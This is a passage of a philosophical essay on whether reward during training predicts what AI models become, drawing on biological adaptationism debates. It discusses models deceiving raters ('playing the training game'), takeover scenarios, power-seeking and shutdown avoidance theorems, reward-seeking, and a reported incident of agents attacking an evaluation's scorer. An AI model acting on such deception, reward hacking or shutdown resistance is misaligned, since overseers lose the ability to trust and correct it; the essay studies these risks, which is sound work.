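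How well selection alone predicts outcomes also depends on how wide a range of outcomes we consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that selection predicts well within a narrow range, where most populations may sit on or near one of a few fitness peaks. Across a much wider range, most possible forms don't occur, and constraints often explain why. By analogy, we might reliably predict from the reward which of two familiar answering styles a model will adopt, but learn very little from it about which of all conceivable AI systems a developer will end up with.

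The three-way split is a good way to sort claims, since a forecast, a ranking of questions and a research policy need different kinds of support. The empirical claim is weakest in its general form. We can test it by specifying a trait, the alternatives to it and the model that training started from, then measuring how much better a forecast based on reward does than one based on something else. Novick's dilemma remains a good check on anyone who explains why a behavior beat the available alternatives and then claims that reward explains the behavior. For example, a scheming model behaves well in training as a means to some other goal it already has. Anyone who predicts that training will produce one has to explain both how a schemer came to be among the available policies and why reward would favor it over the others, or at least not eliminate it.

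## The view that reward predicts what a model will be like

If reward is a strong enough force, a developer can predict what a model will be like just from which behavior scores best. Several well-known arguments about AI risk use this reasoning, and so does one of the main arguments for optimism. Each argument depends on a version of empirical adaptationism about the particular trait it concerns, although nobody making these arguments claims to be an empirical adaptationist, and some of them would probably reject the label.

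Such a prediction has four premises. The behavior has to arise, and it has to earn more reward than the alternatives. It has to be able to change separately from other traits, because otherwise reward for those traits may make it more or less common. Training has to last long enough, and the penalty for departing from the starting model has to be weak enough, for the extra reward to change what the model does. Most published arguments concentrate on whether the behavior earns more reward.

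### Playing to the rater

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers, and finally to earn reward on a wide range of tasks, much of it from human raters. Cotra assumes that this method can produce a model able to do frontier science on its own, that Magma keeps improving the model until it could overpower humanity, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. She assumes this recklessness to ask what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim that it is realistic.

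A model that can do machine learning research would know that it is in training and would understand the people who grade it. Those people make systematic mistakes. If a rater holds a false belief, an answer that confirms it scores higher than a true one. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward by hiding what it had discovered about the solar system. Raters also respond to charm, and they tend to overlook rare disasters and small harms spread across many people. In all these cases, a version of Alex that misleads its raters gets more reward than an honest one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", in which Alex makes its behavior look as good as possible and knowingly disregards what the raters intend whenever that increases its reward.

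The obvious remedies change how Alex deceives, but they don't remove its incentive to deceive. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex gains by manipulating them. If Magma sets traps in which cheating seems to offer more reward, and punishes it, Alex gains by learning to recognize traps. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize power and gives it a large negative reward, training favors an Alex that waits for a better opportunity. Honesty gets less reward than deception as long as the training tasks include even a few cases in which Alex can see that a lie would increase its reward. If Magma somehow removes every such case, honesty only gets the same reward as deception.

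Once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work and people lose track of what the copies are doing, Cotra expects the same strategy to end in a takeover, because Alex could maximize its rewards if it controlled them. She thinks an Alex with other goals would want control too. She says she is not confident in the argument.

Cotra explains in a footnote that "incentivized" means only that a behavior would earn more reward, which leaves open whether training would find that behavior. She believes it would. People have suggested to her that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so that gradient descent would favor it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She replies that it seems "dangerous and brittle to bet" on training that is powerful enough to transform science but too weak to find an alternative to honesty that earns more reward.

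Probably the best general argument for the empirical claim about training starts from the fact that developers can train models to do very difficult things, which few people dispute. If training can produce a model that proves theorems, it should easily produce one that flatters, because flattery is easier and is already common in the human writing that models learn from.

However, training can select strongly for one trait and weakly for another, just as natural selection in a single population can determine whether one gene spreads but barely affect another gene that has a smaller effect on fitness. For example, programming skill earns a lot of reward on many tasks, while misleading raters may earn a little on a few tasks and lose reward whenever a rater notices.

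In training with a penalty, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(advantage/β). Suppose the odds that a model tries to please the rater rather than answering honestly start at 1 to 1,000, and β is 0.05.

| Reward advantage of playing to the rater | Odds multiply by | Final odds | Final frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 1 to 819 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1 to 135 | 0.73% |
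| 0.345 | about 1,000 | about even | 50% |
| 0.5 | about 22,000 | 22 to 1 | 96% |

Suppose that misleading the rater earns 0.5 more reward than honesty on 2 percent of tasks and the same reward on the rest. The average advantage is 0.01, so training hardly changes the model. If misleading the rater earned 0.5 more on every task, honesty would almost disappear. Someone who forecasts only from which strategy earns more reward would predict in both cases that misleading the rater wins.

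The calculation for the 2 percent case assumes that playing to the rater changes the model's outputs on every task, so that the penalty also applies on every task. This was true of Alice and Bob, the two characters in the Gemma experiment, whose answers differed on every prompt. But a cunning model might answer as an honest one would except where a lie would get more reward. The reward advantage and the penalty would then both come from the same 2 percent of tasks, and on those tasks the odds of a misleading answer would rise to 22 to 1. The result is the same if the model has no general strategy and only picks up a habit of flattery on those tasks.

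Reward can make misleading answers very likely in situations where they are rewarded, but we can't tell from the reward whether they come from a general strategy or a narrow habit, such as telling people that their essays are excellent. Cotra's argument depends on the general strategy, because she wants to predict what Alex will do after deployment, in situations unlike its training, and a narrow habit like that would not produce a takeover.

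The fixed numbers may also understate her case. A more capable model notices more of its raters' mistakes, so the advantage of misleading them can grow during training. Modeling the rater also helps with honest work, because a model that works out what a customer really wants will do that work better. Training for helpfulness may therefore strengthen an ability that deception also uses. The ability to deceive would then be partly a byproduct, and could spread even if deception itself earned no reward.

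### Networks that search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Likewise, a network that sorts photographs may just apply many rules of thumb that gradient descent has tuned, without searching. They call a network that does its own searching a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below", because it is an optimizer produced by another optimizer. They worry about such networks partly because a network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

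Their main argument for expecting search is that it copes well with variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Suppose training can supply P bits and the model will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. If training spends all its bits on habits, it has to divide them among the N situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search by itself. The network can use that search afresh in every situation, so the total optimization that each situation receives is

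(P − f(x))/N + x

Another bit of search is worth building whenever it takes fewer than N bits of training to build. In an invented example, P is 10,000 and a network that does x bits of search takes x² bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, the best network does 5 bits of search, which raises the total per situation from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, the best network does 50 bits of search, which raises the total from 100 to 125.

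Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that training will select the value of x that gives the best performance. This assumption is a simple case of the empirical claim, since it goes directly from what would perform best to what training will produce.

Their other argument is about compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a procedure for finding a path through any maze. If training favors short programs, it may produce the search procedure even when the model is trained on only one maze. But this argument doesn't depend on reward, because the list and the procedure both solve the maze and get the same reward. Any preference for the shorter program is an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. An inductive bias towards fast programs would work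 against search, because search takes time.

They treat whether a searching network can arise as a separate question, which they call "reachability". Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a searching network only by a path along which performance improves nearly all the way. This may be a serious obstacle, because half a search procedure may be no better than none. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time is hard for the same reason, since every step has to be a word. Some networks cannot search whatever their training rewards, such as one that only stores a separate answer for every input.

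Search might also arise as a byproduct. A network that predicts what people will do has to represent how they pursue goals, and it might reuse that representation to pursue goals of its own. Language models have plenty of opportunity to learn how people pursue goals from human writing before they are trained with reward.

In 2019, developers spent far more computation on training a typical model than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this favored habits over search, and they expected memory and longer computation to make search easier to learn. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer now have both, and they visibly try one approach, reject it and try another. This makes learned search more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a model has one stable objective behind everything it does. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search alone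 was reason to expect one.

### Power and shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that seem to avoid these complications. The theorems are about Markov decision processes, simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which fixes the probability of each possible next state, and every state has a reward. An optimal policy maximizes total reward, where a reward's weight shrinks by a factor γ with each step into the future.

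They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the largest total reward available from s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because an agent already in s has no control over it. The factor in front converts the total to the scale of a single step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

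The central result depends on a symmetry. Suppose a robot must end up in one of three permanent conditions: shut down, working in the kitchen or working in the garden. Three different rewards can be assigned to these conditions in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. With 1,000 permanent conditions, shutdown is best in one assignment in 1,000. Turner and colleagues prove the general version by swapping rewards between states. Whenever a reward function favors the smaller set of options, a swap produces one that favors the larger set. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

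As a forecast about trained models, this is a pure selection-only model. It assumes the agent is already at the optimum, so the agent's starting point, its training time and the connections between its traits cannot affect the result. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to apply to learned policies anyway, because researchers keep trying to bring those policies closer to the optimum.

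Counting reward functions raises a different problem, because developers do not pick them at random. A developer who rewards a model for stopping when asked has chosen one of the minority of reward functions that favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage some harmful kind of power-seeking.

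Turner later became more cautious. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, write that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A way of choosing policies is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If most of the outcomes it can reach involve the agent staying alive, most settings produce an agent that stays alive. The result covers some agents that learn from experience. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment.

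Retargetability removes the need for perfect selection, but the theorem describes what happens under most settings, and a company trains its model under only one. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* goes further, arguing that the theorems fail to support the kind of power-seeking that predictions of catastrophe require. Keeping Pac-Man alive is certainly very different from overpowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense will take it from others.

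### Breeding models for good conduct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare training with natural selection. Evolution favored people who passed on their genes, but people use contraception. They argue that developers, likewise, should not expect a model to share the aims of its training. One reply is that training is more like dog breeding. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and under what conditions, and they have mostly got what they wanted. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

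Developers similarly choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards. People who favor the comparison think developers have two advantages over breeders. First, gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so developers don't have to wait for a useful mutation. Second, a pretrained model already represents ideas such as human welfare, while a dog's genome does not.

This argument needs the same four premises as Cotra's. Helpful behavior has to arise, which is easy when the training text contains so many helpful people. It has to be separable from behavior that developers don't want, it has to earn more reward than the alternatives, and training has to last long enough for it to become dominant. Cotra thinks that misleading answers will earn more because raters make mistakes, whereas the optimist thinks that good conduct will because developers decide what to reward. Both expect the model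 to become whatever scores best. If reward only weakly shapes a model's character, careless raters are less dangerous than Cotra fears, but the optimist also can't rely as much on careful ones.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only on "external and visible characters". A breeder can reject a dog that bites, but not one that would bite only in circumstances that never came up. Graders who see only a model's answers have the same limitation. The comparison with dogs therefore offers little reassurance about a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being observed.

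Dogs are also evidence against a strong form of the empirical claim. Boudry points out that after thousands of years of breeding for docility, dogs still occasionally bite and resist going to the vet, and cattle and sheep still kick and struggle when in distress. Either breeders never selected hard enough against self-preservation, or they could not remove it without losing something they wanted to keep. So to predict what a dog is like, we need to know about the wolves it descends from as well as what breeders selected for.

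### Does the model want reward?

Even if reward determined how a model behaves in training, that wouldn't imply that the model wants reward. Turner (2022) argues against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, if a robot that earns reward by eating pizza is a reward optimizer, it would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

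Turner thinks that reinforcement learning will not normally produce such an agent. On his account, reward just strengthens whatever computation led to it. If the robot was looking for pizza when the reward came, the reward strengthens its tendency to look for pizza. Reward strengthens the pursuit of reward only if the agent was already pursuing reward. In 2022, Turner thought an agent was unlikely to pursue reward early in training, when it knows nothing about reward, and he expected it to have other goals by the time it learned about reward. People similarly come to care about their friends long before they hear that the brain has a reward system.

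Critics have replied that some systems do optimize reward, such as a program that plans by searching for the moves with the highest predicted score. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely without learning to predict what each action will lead to. Other critics dislike the title because "the optimization target" could mean either what the training algorithm optimizes or what the resulting policy pursues.

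A more serious objection is that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says that in 2022 he didn't fully appreciate how much they already know at that stage, and he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

An empirical adaptationist could answer Turner differently, by saying that the agent's early history hardly matters because enough training will favor a reward optimizer if one is available and earns more than an agent that just likes the task. This is correct in the toy model without a penalty. With a penalty, a small advantage may make almost no difference, as in the 2 percent example. When the reward accurately tracks task completion, an agent that wants pizza and an agent that wants reward earn the same amount, so the reward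 optimizer has no advantage.

Turner's essay is compatible with much of the empirical claim. He can agree that reward strongly affects which behaviors a model shows in training. But he denies that we can infer the model's motives from the reward function, much as a biologist would deny that a finch with a well-adapted beak wants to have as many descendants as possible.

### Agents that study their scorer

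The best current evidence that models care about their scores comes from a 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, reports that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

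Someone who predicts behavior from reward would expect roughly this, because developers train agents on tasks with automatic scorers, and an agent that understands the scorer can often get a better score. Cotra described this kind of behavior four years earlier, when models were much less capable.

But an agent can be interested in the scorer without seeking reward. Examining the scorer may be a habit that was rewarded in training and that the agent now repeats with no further aim. Or the agent may want to finish its task, find the instructions unclear, and turn to the scorer as the most exact statement of the task it can find. It may be imitating the AI systems that chase reward in many stories and articles. Or it may have some other goal that a good score would help it reach.

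The agent's written reasoning may not show whether it is pursuing reward itself. An agent that writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward" may be using "reward" as a loose word for success. Repeatedly having it choose between completing a task and getting a higher score, on many kinds of task, would give better evidence.

The incident is also limited evidence for the empirical claim, because one incident cannot show whether reward predicts the agents' behavior better than the starting model does.

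It does make one premise much harder to doubt, because agents that reason about their scorers and act on that reasoning now exist. If developers keep training such agents with scorers that cheating can fool, reward can strengthen that behavior, and the low starting odds that favored the honest model in the earlier calculation may no longer apply.

### Selection by markets

Competition, as well as gradient descent, might select for dangerous traits. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that competition between companies and between countries already selects among AI systems. As Boudry summarizes the argument, AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, each generation inherits much from the last, and the market keeps the successful ones and discards the rest. Hendrycks expects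 companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI agents to beat their rivals, and he thinks the most effective agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by moral rules.

This process is very different from gradient descent. A market chooses among finished models, each the product of months of work, according to who buys and uses them, while gradient descent makes many small changes to one model's weights. The two can also favor different traits. A company might train a scrupulously honest model and then lose its customers to a rival whose model flatters them. If the company responds by rewarding flattery in its next model, the market has changed what gradient descent selects for, but only because people decided to change the reward.

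Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but say those conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. In their view, selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. The sign of domestication is that people control reproduction, and Boudry wrote in February 2025 that people still decided which AI systems to develop and release. Customers want safe, accurate assistants, and even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that turns on its owners.

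He also argues that fierce competition can make products safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The airline example works because everyone can see a plane crash and knows whose plane it was, but customers can't punish a fault they never notice. If an assistant gives slightly bad advice that pleases its users, or conceals its mistakes well, customers may reward it for the same reason that Cotra's raters reward Alex. Boudry's distinction between blind and guided selection is sound, but the people guiding selection can act only on what they observe.

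Boudry accepts part of Hendrycks's argument. He thinks that if people let highly capable AI systems compete in an environment where the most ruthless ones survive and copy themselves, those systems might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. The debate with Friederich led Boudry to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously and Friederich to worry about them less, though Friederich still worries about other routes to disaster.

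Hendrycks's prediction also depends on competition outweighing everything else that determines which systems survive. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each releases at most a few generations in a year or two. In a population that small, chance matters a lot. A lawsuit, a failed funding round or a quarrel among executives can remove a company and its models from the market, however the models behaved. Deceptive systems could therefore have a commercial advantage and still take many generations to prevail, which would give regulators and customers time to change what the market rewards.

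## The view that selection explains the traits that matter

Someone can doubt that reward predicts most of a model's character and still think that selection explains the traits worth worrying about. An accident in the training data may explain why a chatbot overuses a phrase, but it is not a plausible explanation for an ability to break into a bank's computers. That takes hundreds of steps that have to fit together, and almost every possible setting of the weights produces gibberish.

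The argument for this view, explanatory adaptationism about training, is that complex abilities are very unlikely to arise by chance. A language model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to each of perhaps 50,000 word fragments. The chance that it writes one particular line of code 20 fragments long is about 1 in 10^94, and even if a trillion different lines would work, the chance of writing any of them is only about 1 in 10^82. So if a network regularly writes working programs, something must have favored weights that can do this over weights that can't. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both favor such weights, so the argument applies to either.

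The claim also covers the traits that make a model useful or dangerous. A model with a peculiar goal is harmless if it can't plan, but one that can pursue a goal for weeks despite setbacks could do a lot of good or damage.

### What competent agents have in common

If competence is no accident, competent systems may resemble one another for reasons that don't depend on how they arose. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research program based on this idea. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favor across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants to know an agent's "type signature", a term from programming. It covers the agent's parts (such as goals or a model of the world), what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical system.

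One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule about betting. Suppose gamblers can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on heads each time has the highest average winnings, but only because of a tiny chance of a huge fortune. She will almost certainly go broke. If she stakes half her money each time, she loses about 3 percent per bet in the long run. If she stakes a fifth, she gains about 2 percent per bet, and no other fixed fraction grows faster. After thousands of bets, nearly all the money will belong to gamblers who staked about a fifth, and we can predict this without knowing anything about their psychology.

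Coherence theorems cover choice more generally. Suppose a trading program will pay a dollar to swap an apple for a pear, a dollar to swap the pear for an orange, and a dollar to swap the orange for an apple. After three trades it has the apple it started with and three dollars less. A program whose preferences didn't run in a circle would have kept the money. In Wentworth's summary, any strategy that no alternative beats in every respect is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, which means the agent acts as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest average score.

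These results fit the explanatory claim well because they describe what a successful agent will be like without predicting that training will produce one. Wentworth expects selection to favor the better strategy "all else equal", and that condition makes his argument depend on the empirical claim again. A program that loses three dollars once in a million trades performs almost as well as one that never does, so training may never remove the fault.

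The theorems also describe behavior, and two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. Wentworth lists as an open question whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like internal structure. He says neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of the coherence theorems are quite right for real agents. They failed when he tried to apply them to financial markets, which led him to a version for agents with internal states. Such an agent can have several utility functions and trade them off without waste.

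DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of Wentworth's essay, likes the program but worries about the word "agent". The coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on how an outcome is reached, and cover every pair of options. Humans don't meet these conditions. A language model that has only been pretrained may not be an agent in the usual sense, so theorems about agents might not apply to some of the most powerful systems.

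DragonGod hopes selection theorems will do for AI safety what complexity theory did for algorithms. Complexity theory can show, for example, how many comparisons a program needs to sort ten names. The names can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and in the worst case each comparison of two names rules out at most half of the remaining orders. So any program that sorts them by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, no matter who wrote it or what computer it runs on.

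But the limit is the same whether the program sorts the names from A to Z or from Z to A. Similarly, coherence theorems imply that an efficient agent acts as if it had a utility function, but not which outcomes that function ranks highest. The successful gamblers may want their money for medicine or for yachts. So we can learn a lot from this kind of theorem about how a competent AI would pursue its goals, but very little about what those goals would be.

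### The argument from contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares also separate ability from goals. In chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they compare AI training to the evolution of a species that invented contraception.

An obvious objection is that most people still want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to father thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, even though the children would no longer carry their genes. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review of the book, *If Anything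 Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the general principle as the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing what process selected or trained it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think selection explains how humans became intelligent, which is Godfrey-Smith's explanatory claim applied to abilities. But they deny that anyone could have predicted human desires from what selection favored, which amounts to rejecting his empirical claim for goals. They don't use his terms themselves.

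The explanatory claim implies that a superintelligent AI, if one exists, got its abilities from some kind of optimization, but not that one will ever exist. The book's main thesis doesn't depend on that forecast, since it concerns what happens *if* anyone builds such a system "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). But Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger is close, and for that they need the empirical claim restricted to abilities, that more training will keep producing more ability.

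Even there, they don't think selection explains everything. Another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, suggests that language models in 2024 seemed shallow partly because of their architecture. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a word fragment. Models that reason at length in writing can take many more. The supplement calls this explanation a wild guess. It explains a trait by a constraint, which is the kind of explanation Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider.

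### Can abilities and goals come apart?

There is a good reason to treat a model's competence and its goals differently. Arithmetic mistakes reduce a model's reward whatever its goals are, but a strange goal lowers reward only if it changes what the model does. The difference persists after training. An engineer with false beliefs about steel can learn from her bridges falling down, whatever country she works in, but nothing comparable corrects an engineer who builds excellent bridges for a bad purpose.

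The human example supports this less well than it seems to, because it describes abilities broadly and goals in detail. When both are described at the same level, they match what selection favored about equally well. No ancestor had more children because she could prove theorems or land a probe on Mars. These skills are byproducts of a general ability to solve problems, so at a detailed level, our abilities differ from what selection favored as much as our goals do. We could say instead that selection favored general problem-solving, which people now apply to rockets. But then we should also say that selection favored love of children, a taste for sweet food and a wish for friends, which people now apply to adopted children, sucralose and strangers on the internet.

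Developers mind unexpected generalization more in a model's goals than in its problem-solving. A model whose problem-solving extends to new subjects becomes more capable, which helps it pursue almost any goal. But if its goals extend to new objects in an unexpected way, they may no longer match its developers' goals. The asymmetry can therefore be defended on the grounds that many different minds would count as competent, but far fewer would have acceptable goals.

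*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) presents a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist who disagree about how precisely developers must get an AI's goals right. The pessimist supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of information about those goals right. A random guess would then succeed about once in 10^30 attempts, and methods that supply a few of the bits would hardly help. The optimist thinks an approximation might be good enough, just as a reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play would still be worth having with a few wrong lines. Neither the explanatory claim nor the empirical one can settle how close the approximation must be.

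### Two levels of learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution went the way it did because of features that AI training lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. People who expect one often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

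Pope attributes the human leap to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass knowledge on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers can't make a comparable gain by saving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they already use most of their computing power to train one big model directly.

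Pope makes a similar point about goals. He argues that people learn throughout their lives, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. Someone who grew up with contraception formed their goals in the modern environment, not on the savanna, so Pope doesn't count contraception as a case of a system that learned in one environment and then misbehaved in another.

This weakens both halves of the inference from evolution. Human power grew enormously while genes changed very little, so natural selection may explain the brain without explaining most of what people now do with it. The explanatory claim holds only if "selection" also covers learning within a lifetime. Natural selection also adjusted human desires only indirectly, by adjusting genes that build brains, which then acquire desires. This indirect route may explain why human desires match reproductive success so poorly,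 whereas gradient descent changes the very network that will do the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. In their supplement on evolved species, they point out that natural selection had to fit everything into about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way to make them look that way was to make them good friends. The genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake it. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need to make a model sincere.

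This is a reasonable argument about constraint, but the extra capacity also lets developers specify good conduct in much more detail. Davis's optimist compares evolution to a trainer who announces only the final score, and says developers can instead supply billions of examples of the output they want. The pessimist replies that such training produces whatever seems good to the people judging the output. Gradient descent's greater capacity therefore widens the range of minds that training could produce, but we can't infer from it which of them training will produce.

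Pope's reply doesn't refute a more modest claim. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online discussion, includes the remark that evolution is a perfectly fine example of a point Turner also makes, that a system need not want the reward it was trained on. One example is enough to refute the idea that training always installs its own criterion as a goal, whatever the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often training fails to do so. Charlie Steiner, another participant, adds that evolution might become a better comparison if future AI systems do a lot of their own learning after training, because they would then have two levels of learning, as animals do.

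### What was selection aiming at?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects the premise that evolution was optimizing humans for reproductive success. Sotala's example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene for lightness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. In the next generation, the share of the lightness gene rises from 60 to 67.5 percent. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of its genes, the lightness gene has a fitness of 45 and the alternative gene has a fitness of 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favored lightness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

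In Sotala's view, the same applies when birds do the selecting. Factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths spread, and pale moths returned when the air became cleaner. "Fitness" refers to a different color in each period. In humans, selection favored a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and people still have these desires. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78 percent of respondents had children or wanted them.

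Limiting family size is not new. Anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things. He suggests that if developers select an AI consistently for a single aim, its goals might be more stable than ours have been.

If Sotala is right, human evolution is evidence *for* the empirical claim about goals, because someone who knew what selection favored in our ancestors could have predicted that their descendants would want sex, sweet food and healthy children. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* similarly calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection".

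A commenter on Sotala's essay objects that the breeder and the birds are not alike. The breeder chooses a color, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the favored color follows from that. Because color keeps changing to suit survival, survival and reproduction describe the target better than any color does. The commenter compares this to training AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents may earn reward early in training and stop earning it later, but it would be strange to conclude that the program wasn't being trained to win. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout, whereas natural selection can favor a trait and then its opposite.

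In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had already granted part of Sotala's point. He agrees that evolution can't want anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it would have preferred many descendants or many copies of our genes. But this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might find human wishes just as hard to pin down, and might not care much about them anyway.

Both descriptions of evolution seem acceptable, and the choice between them matters less than it appears to. Developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and the process that made humans would count as a success if they had wanted creatures that love their children but a failure if they had wanted creatures that copy their genes. Sotala eventually distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker one, that a goal which served some purpose in training may stop serving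 it when circumstances change. He rejects the stronger claim that we should expect the resulting behavior to depart from that purpose so far as to be unrecognizable. His critic thinks the weaker version is enough to support a warning about AI.

Rejecting the empirical claim for goals justifies a warning but not the near-certainty in the book's title, because it only denies that goals can be predicted from selection *alone*. A developer who also knows the pretraining text and has studied the starting model might predict them fairly well. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that such knowledge won't help enough. They argue that a model can learn to predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. That is true, but it leaves open how often a model trained on kind words and then rewarded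 for kind behavior ends up with something like kindness.

### Important to whom?

Godfrey-Smith allowed that the ranking of questions might rest on what we care about. If it does, someone has to decide whose concerns count. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's view that design matters so much to biologists like Dawkins because explaining it is part of "developing and defending a secular worldview". That project matters much more to people who argue about God than to people who breed wheat.

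AI safety seems to offer a better answer. A trait that could help a system kill or impoverish large numbers of people matters to those people, whatever their philosophical interests. Competence ranks high by this practical standard, since a system has to be capable to do damage on that scale.

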